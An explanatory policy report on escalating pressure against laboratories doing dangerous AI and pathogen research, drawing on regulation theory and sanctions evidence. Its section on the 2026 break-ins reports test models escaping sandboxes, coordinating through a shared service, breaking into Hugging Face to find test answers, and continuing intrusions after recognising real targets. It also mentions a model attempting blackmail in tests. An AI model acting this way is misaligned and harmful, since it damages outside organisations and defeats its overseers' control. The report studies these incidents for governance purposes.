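# Graduated pressure on laboratories doing dangerous research: from collaboration offers to funding cuts and export controls

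## Which laboratories, which dangers, and who can put pressure on them

Some research can do severe harm before anyone has sold or published the results. A virus can escape from the laboratory that altered it, and an AI model under test can break into other people's computers. When a laboratory continues work that outsiders think is too dangerous, the outsiders can respond in ways that range from offering help with safety to cutting off money and supplies to forbidding the work by law. Graduated pressure means applying these responses in order, from the mildest to the most severe, and easing them when the laboratory changes its behavior.

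The newest laboratories to face graduated pressure are frontier AI developers, the companies and institutes that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Governments have dealt for much longer with nuclear laboratories and with laboratories that alter dangerous pathogens.

### Dangerous thresholds

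A dangerous threshold is a stated level of capability or hazard beyond which research could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If the threshold isn't written down in advance, a laboratory and its critics can argue indefinitely about whether the laboratory has gone too far.

AI developers write such lines into safety frameworks, their published policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before the company deploys it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical level for cyberattack as the ability to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no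 human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

The biological example is gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties. By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. That year Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. In 2017 the US health department decided to review grant proposals for such research if they involved a pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death.

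Reviewers can apply that test to a proposal before anyone touches the virus, but an AI developer usually learns what a model can do by testing it after building it. In August 2026, after evaluating its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Four weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model with added protections as GPT-6 Astra, its first at the Critical level.

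Crossing a threshold need not mean stopping. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a capability threshold, which marks a capability that requires adequate safeguards, from a red line, which marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. OpenAI's Critical level is a capability threshold.

The developers also set their own thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, objected to this when Google reported that a Gemini model had passed an early-warning alert and that its successors might reach the full threshold within months. Companies can also change the thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new tier of levels in an April 2026 update, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that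 OpenAI was rewriting its rules. The 166 experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Apart from disclosure, they did not agree on what a company should do after a model crosses one.

### Research, internal use and release

Pressure on one stage of a laboratory's work, whether research, internal use or release, may not affect the others. In the research stage, a laboratory trains and tests a model, or alters a virus and infects animals with it. Internal use begins when an AI developer has its own staff use a model in their work. Release happens when outsiders can use or download the model. The nearest equivalent in biology is publishing the method or sending out samples.

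Developers' internal use of their own models has no close counterpart in biology, and it matters more and more because developers now use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company delegating more and more of its AI development to AI systems. The end point of that trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor.

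Anthropic's latest restraints apply at different stages. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that chief executive Dario Amodei had put off pre-training, the first large phase of training, for the next model until at least January, which restrains research. Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each frontier-advancing model in research on its successors, which restrains internal use. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described Amodei's essay on these measures as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A pause in release alone would let training and internal use continue.

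Companies' written commitments are similarly uneven. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve developers. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions for halting deployment but not development.

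### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated computers without open internet access, and OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the isolation and passed notes to one another through a shared internal service. They reached the internet and, without any human directing them to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

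Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*, reported that Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew where the attack came from. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alarms set off an investigation on July 19, and the company disclosed its part on July 21.

In late May, before the breach, an internal team at OpenAI saw models reaching the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a second alert came on June 27 and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

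OpenAI puts much of the blame on training, which had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. The test made this worse because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. OpenAI had also left its monitoring of the models' written reasoning switched off for these evaluations. It later estimated that the monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

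OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The account of what staff knew in May and June therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making models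 behave as intended).

That explanation fits some of the runs better than others. The newest of the three models stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, concluded that it was not, and published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. Opus 4.7, the oldest, identified its target as a real company in all four of its runs and continued each time. Although a badly configured test can explain how Opus 4.7 got out, it hardly explains why the model continued after identifying the company as real.

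At both companies the harm came from testing, which many rules do not cover. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins once a model is on the market, and the model mainly responsible at OpenAI was never put on the market. In the United States, several developers have agreed to show the authorities new models before release. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that this arrangement is voluntary and would not stop a model still in testing. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei has since proposed closing this gap by letting regulators block training and internal deployment as well as commercial release.

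### Why a laboratory carries on

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", and both companies have since slowed some of their work, but neither has stopped building more capable models. Rivalry is the reason they discuss most openly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Rivalry has also influenced safety frameworks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed its policy to allow the release of a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

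Precautions take computing power and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in a field where a few months often separate the leading US companies. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful firms do not fall behind, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Despite their rivalry, both OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some training on their own, but only briefly. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two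 weeks, and Anthropic paused pre-training for at least six.

A laboratory may also sincerely think the danger is smaller than its critics do. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in tests, and judged that this and similar behaviour posed no major new risk. Newman and colleagues read the same report as grounds for refusing releases. Sometimes the developer is more worried than its critics. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* covers sceptics of Anthropic's own warning. The experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues pointed to a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk, which leaves room for honest disagreement. They also warned that companies may understate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such understatement from honest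 disagreement.

The expected benefit of the research also matters. OpenAI argues that models good at cyberattacks should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew a similar lesson from being the victim, and wrote that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions. Supporters of the bird flu experiments argued that knowing which mutations allow the virus to spread would help health agencies watch for them in nature.

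Money already spent on a half-finished training run or a purpose-built laboratory is a sunk cost, and strictly it gives no reason to continue. But finishing the project costs much less than doing all of it, and still yields the full result. Pressure should therefore meet less resistance before a large project begins. Consistent with this, Anthropic's voluntary delay was of a run it had not started, and the largest run that OpenAI voluntarily put on hold in August was still being planned.

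### Who holds which lever

A laboratory's home government has the most direct powers, since it can make laws, demand documents and order a company to stop. After the Hugging Face break-in, fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve its records, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a model that has escaped control. The federal government can also use export law, as it already has against Anthropic.

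A foreign government can set terms for companies that want to sell in its territory. The Indian Express reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission before they went public, and that the Commission has been making inquiries since. A foreign government has less influence when the laboratory has no customers there or the dangerous model never goes on sale. It must then rely on diplomacy with the laboratory's own government, or on control over something the laboratory needs to import.

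Public funders can refuse a grant or attach conditions to it, which gives them great influence over university biologists but little over AI companies funded by private capital and sales. Investors in those companies can in principle make their funding depend on safety, though their returns usually depend on the company pressing ahead. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing may have more influence, because frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, the processing power for training and running them. But a supplier that refuses to sell loses a large customer, possibly to a competitor.

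A large customer that can choose among several willing laboratories can press them to show less restraint as well as more. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a dispute in which Anthropic had rejected an arrangement with the US military, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept it. The employees accused officials of playing the companies against one another to weaken their ethical limits.

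Rival laboratories can share safety methods, agree on common standards or set an example, as Anthropic did in a small way when it began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Staff can also put pressure on their employers, because they know what happens at the research stage long before any customer or regulator does and are hard to replace. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development should that become necessary, in effect seeking a power that neither they nor their employers had. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi.

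### The ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered set of responses, from mild to severe, for use as a laboratory continues or stops risky work.

| Step | What the laboratory faces | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Help with safety work, or a safer way to the same goal | Rival laboratories, funders, governments |
| Request | A call for voluntary testing, disclosure or a pause | Governments, customers, staff |
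| Condition | Money, supplies or contracts that continue only with stated safeguards | Funders, investors, suppliers, customers |
| Withdrawal | The loss of a grant, contract or supply; at worst debarment, a formal ban on public grants or contracts for a set period | Funders, investors, suppliers, customers |
| Export control | A need for government permission before chips, models or findings go abroad | The government of the exporting country |
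| Order | An investigation, a fine or a binding instruction to stop a stated activity | The home government, or a foreign one where the laboratory does business |
| Prohibition | A law against the research itself | The home legislature; elsewhere, only by agreement between states |

Graduated pressure also needs stated conditions that a laboratory can meet to have the pressure reduced or ended. OpenAI set a simple condition of this kind for its own pause in August 2026, allowing each suspended piece of work on Astra to resume once it met the new security requirements.

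## Why pressure is applied in steps, and when steps work

The idea of an escalation ladder comes from research on how governments enforce business law. Officials and scholars had long disagreed about whether companies obey only when they fear punishment or whether persuasion is enough. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that regulators need both, and should choose between them based on how the company behaves.

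### Responsive regulation

Under responsive regulation, an agency starts with persuasion, moves to a harsher measure if the company refuses or cheats, and returns to persuasion once the company complies. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. The political scientist John Scholz had already applied it to regulation, which he modelled as a prisoner's dilemma played over many rounds. A company can gain by cheating in any one round, but if the agency retaliates and forgives promptly, it gains more by cooperating steadily.

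Ayres and Braithwaite drew the agency's measures as a pyramid. In their example, the agency starts with persuasion, then escalates to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the permanent loss of the company's licence. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most enforcement should happen there.

One reason to start with persuasion is that it costs less than litigation. Another comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and pharmaceutical companies, which suggested that many managers wanted to do the job properly but became less willing when inspectors treated them as crooks. Companies that feel persecuted also teach one another how to resist. The agency then writes narrower rules, and the companies' lawyers look for the gaps.

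But persuasion alone invites exploitation. Chester Bowles, who had worked on American price controls during the Second World War, concluded that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if they believed that the 5% would be punished. These figures are one official's impression rather than measurements, but they explain why a regulator might keep a severe sanction that it seldom uses, mainly to show other firms that evaders will be punished.

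An agency whose only sanction is severe is in a weak position. If all it can do is take a television station off the air, it can hardly ever use that power, and the station knows it. Intermediate steps give the agency a credible response to moderate offences. They also discourage stalling, because even a company that could comply cheaply may do better by dragging out negotiations unless the penalty grows in the meantime. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the agency to give plenty of warning before each step and enough time to comply.

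A classification of 96 Australian regulatory agencies gives the theory some support. One group had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting production on oil rigs, but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns". However, the classification could not show whether they achieved their goals, and an agency that has grown too close to its industry would also leave its powers unused.

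Braithwaite later added rewards to the scheme. His *Responsive regulation* describes a second pyramid, made up of supports, that builds on what companies already do well. For instance, industry leaders raise their own standards and then bring lagging companies up to them.

### When stopping pays

A short calculation shows how threats, offers and forgiveness fit together. Suppose that continuing its research is worth G to a laboratory, and that if it continues there is a probability p of a sanction costing S. On average, continuing is worth G − p·S. If the laboratory stops, it receives V, the value of whatever others have offered it. But it may suffer a sanction even then, with probability q and cost T, so stopping is worth V − q·T. The laboratory does better by stopping when

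p·S − q·T + V > G.

Suppose a laboratory would gain 100, in any unit of money, by continuing its research. If it continues, it faces an even chance of a sanction costing 160. If it stops, it receives help worth 30. When stopping is certain to prevent the sanction, the laboratory avoids an expected loss of 80 and gains 30 in help. The total of 110 is more than it would gain by continuing, so it stops. If the threat and the offer stay the same but the laboratory still has a one-in-five chance of the sanction after stopping, the value of stopping falls by 32 to 78, and it continues.

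| Situation, with G = 100 | p | S | q | T | V | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping ends the threat | 0.5 | 160 | 0 | – | 30 | 110 | Stops |
| Stopping leaves a one-in-five risk | 0.5 | 160 | 0.2 | 160 | 30 | 78 | Continues |
| No offer of help | 0.5 | 160 | 0 | – | 0 | 80 | Continues |
| A huge sanction that few expect | 0.1 | 600 | 0 | – | 30 | 90 | Continues |
| A small penalty that stays regardless | 0.5 | 160 | 1 | 15 | 30 | 95 | Continues |

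When the sanction is equally severe whether or not the laboratory stops (T = S), the rule becomes (p − q)·S + V > G. The effect of the sanction's severity is then proportional to the gap between the two probabilities. In the example, any sanction above 140 is enough if a laboratory that stops faces no risk of punishment. If it still faces a one-in-five risk, the sanction has to exceed 233. If punishment is equally likely whether the laboratory stops or not, no sanction is severe enough, and the offer of help would have to be worth more than the research.

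This is why fairness and off-ramps matter as much as severity. A laboratory that has stopped may still be punished if the regulator makes a mistake or changes its demands, or if a second agency acts on what the laboratory admitted to the first. Some sanctions are also slow to lift. With the original sanction of 160, the laboratory in the example will continue its research if the risk of being punished after stopping is above about 6%. An off-ramp lowers that risk by stating in advance what the laboratory must do to end the pressure. It works only if the laboratory believes that those applying the pressure will keep their word.

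Harsher measures can even be counterproductive. Suppose a government doubles the sanction in the example to 320, but the new sanction is so hard to reverse that the laboratory thinks it has a 30% chance of suffering it even after stopping. The left side is then 0.2 × 320 + 30 = 94, which is less than under the milder sanction with a dependable off-ramp.

The probabilities in the rule are the laboratory's own estimates, which may be wrong. In a study that Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, British water-pollution inspectors got results even though the courts imposed very small fines. The inspectors played up the humiliation of a court appearance and made prosecution seem inevitable. Such a bluff works only until a company with good lawyers tests it, and frontier AI developers can afford them.

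Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, modelled companies as weighing the costs and gains of both complying and not complying. They contrasted this model with the common assumption among policymakers that higher penalties automatically produce more compliance.

The rule is limited because it treats a laboratory as one decision-maker who knows all the numbers, whereas a real laboratory contains scientists, managers and investors who want different things. It also treats the gain from continuing as fixed. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, objected that competition and industry culture often influence companies far more than regulators do. Among rival AI developers, equal pressure on all of them reduces each developer's gain from continuing, while pressure on only one leaves that developer's gain unchanged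 or increases it.

A laboratory may also be able to move out of the regulator's reach. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a draft essay from 2026, makes a similar calculation for developers who can stay outside a voluntary international scheme. Honest members run some risk of being fined by mistake, so a very large fine deters them from joining. If cheats have a 50% chance of being fined and honest members have a 6% chance (both figures are invented), the fine works only if it is between about two and ten times what membership is worth. Better detection of cheating has no such upper limit, because it does not deter honest members.

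### Evidence from regulators

Many agencies have adopted responsive regulation, but few researchers have tested it. Ivec and Braithwaite (2015), in *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, collected dozens of examples, including Australia's regulators of gene technology and of radiation and nuclear safety, which oversee laboratories. They did not evaluate whether the examples worked and warned that some agencies might have endorsed the principles without applying them.

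The most direct test concerned the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces the law on cartels and misleading conduct. Researchers sent a questionnaire to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses in 2004 and 2005, and 999 (43%) replied. Nielsen and Parker's *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009) used the survey to examine how firms thought the commission reacted to them during an investigation, and how the firms reacted in turn.

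Nielsen and Parker found that the commission rarely used tit-for-tat, so their study is only weak evidence on whether it works. Where firms did report it, there was a little evidence that it changed their behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. The study also looked for a gentler version of responsive regulation based on restorative justice, which tries to repair harm through dialogue. There was clearer evidence that this version affected firms' attitudes, but it showed no effect on their behaviour.

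In a second analysis of the survey, *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) sorted 898 of the firms by their opinion of the commission. About 46% saw it as threatening and not very fair, 35% as fair but unthreatening, and 19% as both tough and fair. The firms that saw it as tough and fair reported doing about as much practical compliance work as those that simply felt threatened. They also felt a stronger duty to obey the law and were less inclined to resist the commission. The firms that saw it as fair but unthreatening reported less compliance work than either other group.

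Parker and Nielsen then separated the effects of toughness and fairness, controlling for each firm's size, resources, management and past dealings with the commission. Firms whose belief in likely and severe enforcement was one standard deviation higher did 0.23 standard deviations more compliance work. Firms whose belief in the commission's justice was one standard deviation higher showed 0.12 standard deviations less resistance, but the difference in their compliance work (0.02) was too small to distinguish from zero. A firm's resources were more strongly associated with compliance work (0.34) than any opinion of the regulator.

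On this evidence, fear affects behaviour more than fairness does. This seems to contradict the decision rule, but the survey measured whether firms thought the commission treated businesses justly in general, not whether they expected punishment after complying, which is what q measures. The figures also correlate firms' opinions with their descriptions of themselves, so firms that already comply may simply think better of the regulator. The result for resistance may matter more for laboratories than for ordinary businesses, because outsiders depend heavily on a laboratory's cooperation to learn what it is doing.

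Field studies have tested parts of the ladder. In *The Tone from Above*, Van Duin, Dekker and colleagues (2018) worked with the Dutch financial markets authority to test whether firms would report better information if the authority told them it was taking a supportive approach. The study was a registered report, meaning that the researchers committed to their predictions before they knew the results. They found no average effect on reporting quality and no difference by company size, although time horizon did make a difference. This is a reason to expect little from a friendly announcement alone, but such an announcement is only the bottom step, so the result does not count against the ladder as a whole.

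*Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement* (2017) came closer to testing the sequence. It describes a quasi-experiment, a comparison without full random assignment, on businesses involved in theft and evasion of American-style sales taxes. Officials worked closely with each business and put off harsher penalties as long as it cooperated. The study reported better enforcement outcomes, but its design makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the deferred penalties and how much from the extra attention.

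Inspectors also find the method hard to carry out. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, observed, interviewed and surveyed inspectors, and found that they used different styles in comparable cases. Businesses tended to see the inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be, which is a problem for a strategy that relies on companies reading the signals correctly. In Australia, Welsh (2009), in *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation*, found that the securities regulator's use of civil penalties differed from the pyramid in theory.

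Reviewers disagree about whether the evidence shows that responsive regulation works. Braithwaite lists several publications as evidence that it does. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), which introduced a review of the evidence from Victoria University of Wellington, concluded that nobody yet knew whether it outperforms the alternatives on average, or in which circumstances it works best. Its companion piece, *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), warned that officials who lack guidance or training may use their extra discretion inconsistently or play favourites. Frontier AI developers are few enough that one small team could handle them all, which should help with consistency, but favouritism is the greater danger when each company is large and well connected.

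The evidence seems to support combining a credible threat with fair treatment, and it gives little reason to rely on either alone. No study has shown that raising pressure one step at a time is the best way to combine them.

### Evidence from economic sanctions

Governments have a much longer record of pressuring one another than of pressuring laboratories. The 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, examined 115 cases since 1914 and judged about a third of them successful. It scored each case on how far the target did what the sanctioning government wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. Sanctions did better when the demand was modest, which is a reason to ask a laboratory to stop one stated activity rather than to close.

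Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in many of the others. His count would put the success rate below 5%. The counts differ because Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott credited sanctions that contributed to a result, while Pape required that sanctions achieve the result without force. His test is somewhat too strict for graduated pressure, since each step is supposed to be more effective because harsher ones can follow.

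Both counts probably understate what threats achieve. A government may give way to a threat before anyone imposes sanctions, and the case then never enters the list. Political scientists such as Daniel Drezner call this a selection effect. Suppose that 55 of 100 threats succeed at once, and the other 45 lead to sanctions, 15 of which succeed. A list of sanctions would show a success rate of one third, although pressure had worked in 70 of the 100 cases. The true proportions are unknown, and a full count would also have to include empty threats that governments dropped.

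The decision rule predicts this pattern, because the targets that endure sanctions are mostly those that gain a lot from continuing or that doubted the threat. More of the same pressure is unlikely to move them. So when a laboratory has already ignored a credible warning, the next step has to change more than the tone, for instance by making the sanction more certain or improving the offer.

How far the record applies to a laboratory depends on where it is. A government can make a sanction close to certain for a laboratory in its own country, but with a foreign laboratory it is in much the same position as the governments in these studies, particularly if the laboratory's own state wants the research to continue.

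### When one failure is irreversible

The main objection to raising pressure step by step is that some dangers leave no time for it. Baldwin and Black note that a regulator controlling a potentially catastrophic risk may have to go straight to the higher levels. An agency using tit-for-tat must accept being cheated at least once before it applies more pressure. In most nursing homes the agency can then correct the result, but nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread between people.

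Even a small risk adds up when pressure increases slowly. Suppose a project has a 1% chance each month of an irreversible accident, and the government spends three months on each of three mild steps before ordering it to stop. The chance of an accident during those nine months is about 9%. If the accident would kill a great many people, no saving in legal costs or goodwill could justify the delay.

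Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave reasons in *Frontier AI Regulation* to put frontier AI in this class. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and models can spread quickly, which makes safeguards easy to get around. A government might find out that persuasion had failed only after the model was beyond its control.

Threats of later punishment are also weaker against this kind of danger. A laboratory cannot lose more than it has, so S has a maximum, even though the harm to others could be unlimited. And if the laboratory believes that an accident will not happen, a penalty for causing one will have little effect on its decisions. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised a related problem with companies that do not respond rationally to penalties. For those companies they wanted incapacitating sanctions, such as revoking a licence, which remove the ability to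 do harm even if the threat does not deter the company.

Defenders of graduated pressure reply that it doesn't have to start at the lowest step. Braithwaite describes the preference for lower steps as a presumption that strong evidence can override. Baldwin and Black would start higher if the risk is great, or if the firms causing the problem are known to ignore advice. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licensing the deployment of frontier models, and possibly their development. Licensing reverses the usual order because the work is forbidden until the developer satisfies the regulator, and persuasion takes place during the application.

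The reply is sound but incomplete, because starting with severe pressure also has drawbacks. The regulator must know early that the work is dangerous, and Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators of frontier AI have limited expertise and access to information. They would have to get much of their information from the laboratory. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, inspectors who arrived as friendly persuaders heard far more than those who arrived as law enforcers, and some managers led them to the files that documented a problem. If a regulator starts with a ban, it may stop one project, but the laboratory may then tell it nothing about the next.

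A regulator that starts with severe measures will also find it difficult to return to milder ones. Baldwin and Black note that punitive sanctions can damage the relationship on which persuasion depends, and that the constant threat of sanctions can make truly voluntary compliance impossible. Starting with severe measures will also sometimes stop research that was safe. If the laboratory affected cannot then clear itself quickly, others will conclude that cooperation offers little protection, and under the decision rule even a small doubt of that kind is enough to make them continue their research.

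These drawbacks are smallest where a written threshold already defines when research becomes dangerous and someone outside the laboratory can tell when a project is approaching it. The regulator can then use the threshold to choose the first step, starting with persuasion for work well below it and a compulsory halt for work close to it. Where the danger is uncertain but possibly irreversible, a short compulsory pause with a stated condition for ending it is more suitable than a fine or a permanent ban. The pause removes the hazard while the regulator investigates, and it harms the laboratory relatively little if the research turns out to be safe.

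## Collaboration offers, voluntary testing and informal requests

A government has to know about dangerous research before it can halt it. With frontier AI, it finds out mostly by asking developers. Under voluntary agreements, developers let government testers examine new models and get expert help finding flaws in return. Since June 2026, US officials have also asked developers to limit who can use a new model, without invoking any legal power.

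### What each side gives and gets

The best-known government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They contribute skilled staff and knowledge of real threats, some of it classified. The developer provides a model that few outsiders have seen, the computing power to run it and engineers who can explain it. If the tests go well, the developer can tell customers that outsiders have checked its safeguards. If officials object to something, the developer finds out while changes are still easy to make.

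OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such exchange. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf, so the testers could learn how it worked. After the release, they attacked it and found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem, and CAISI learned how this new kind of product can fail.

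Nonprofit evaluators make a similar bargain. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, since anyone can download the models. It has evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies. An evaluator that wants to examine one of their models before release needs the developer's permission, and has to consider whether the developer will refuse access next time if the report is harsh.

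Voluntary testing can give an evaluator considerable access. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, so that METR could assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

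The response to a bad result depends on the kind of problem. A security flaw with a known repair is easy to resolve because the developer also wants it fixed. An evaluator that disputes a developer's claim that a model is safe can do little except publish. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating AI research. It published its original review along with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and promised a further update if the final text differed enough to change its opinion. This gave Anthropic a reason to make the revisions, since readers could compare the two reviews.

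### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a federal process for reviewing new models. Developers can give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before they release it to other trusted partners. These partners then get early access, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency will administer classified benchmarks as part of the process.

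Industry weakened the order before Trump signed it. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, but some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations.

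The order expressly gives officials no power to refuse a release. The Miami Herald's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" for new models. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) records that the White House also said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. On the government's account, officials look at a model and may comment on it, but they do not approve it.

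Some critics thought this was far too little. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who said companies could not be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily. Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's admission that AI was a threat but said the order did almost nothing about it.

The order gives developers no obvious reason to submit models they never plan to release, a point neither critic mentioned. One such model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in a month later.

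### The requests to Meta and OpenAI

By late June the administration was asking individual companies for more than the order required. The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* relays a New York Times report of June 23 that officials had been pressing Meta by email to agree to share its models for government review. Meta was the only major US developer without such an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with federal testers for some time, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May.

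Meta had launched its Muse Spark model in April without such an agreement. It replied publicly that it was still working through the details and hoped to sign soon, so this was more a delay than an open refusal. Meta had also given METR access to internal models a few months earlier, which suggests it did not object to outside testing in general. A company that holds out after every rival has signed attracts attention, and this kind of pressure takes the government very little effort.

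The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices made a more demanding request of OpenAI, asking it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. According to *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026), the US government had never before tried to limit the rollout of a frontier model ahead of its public release.

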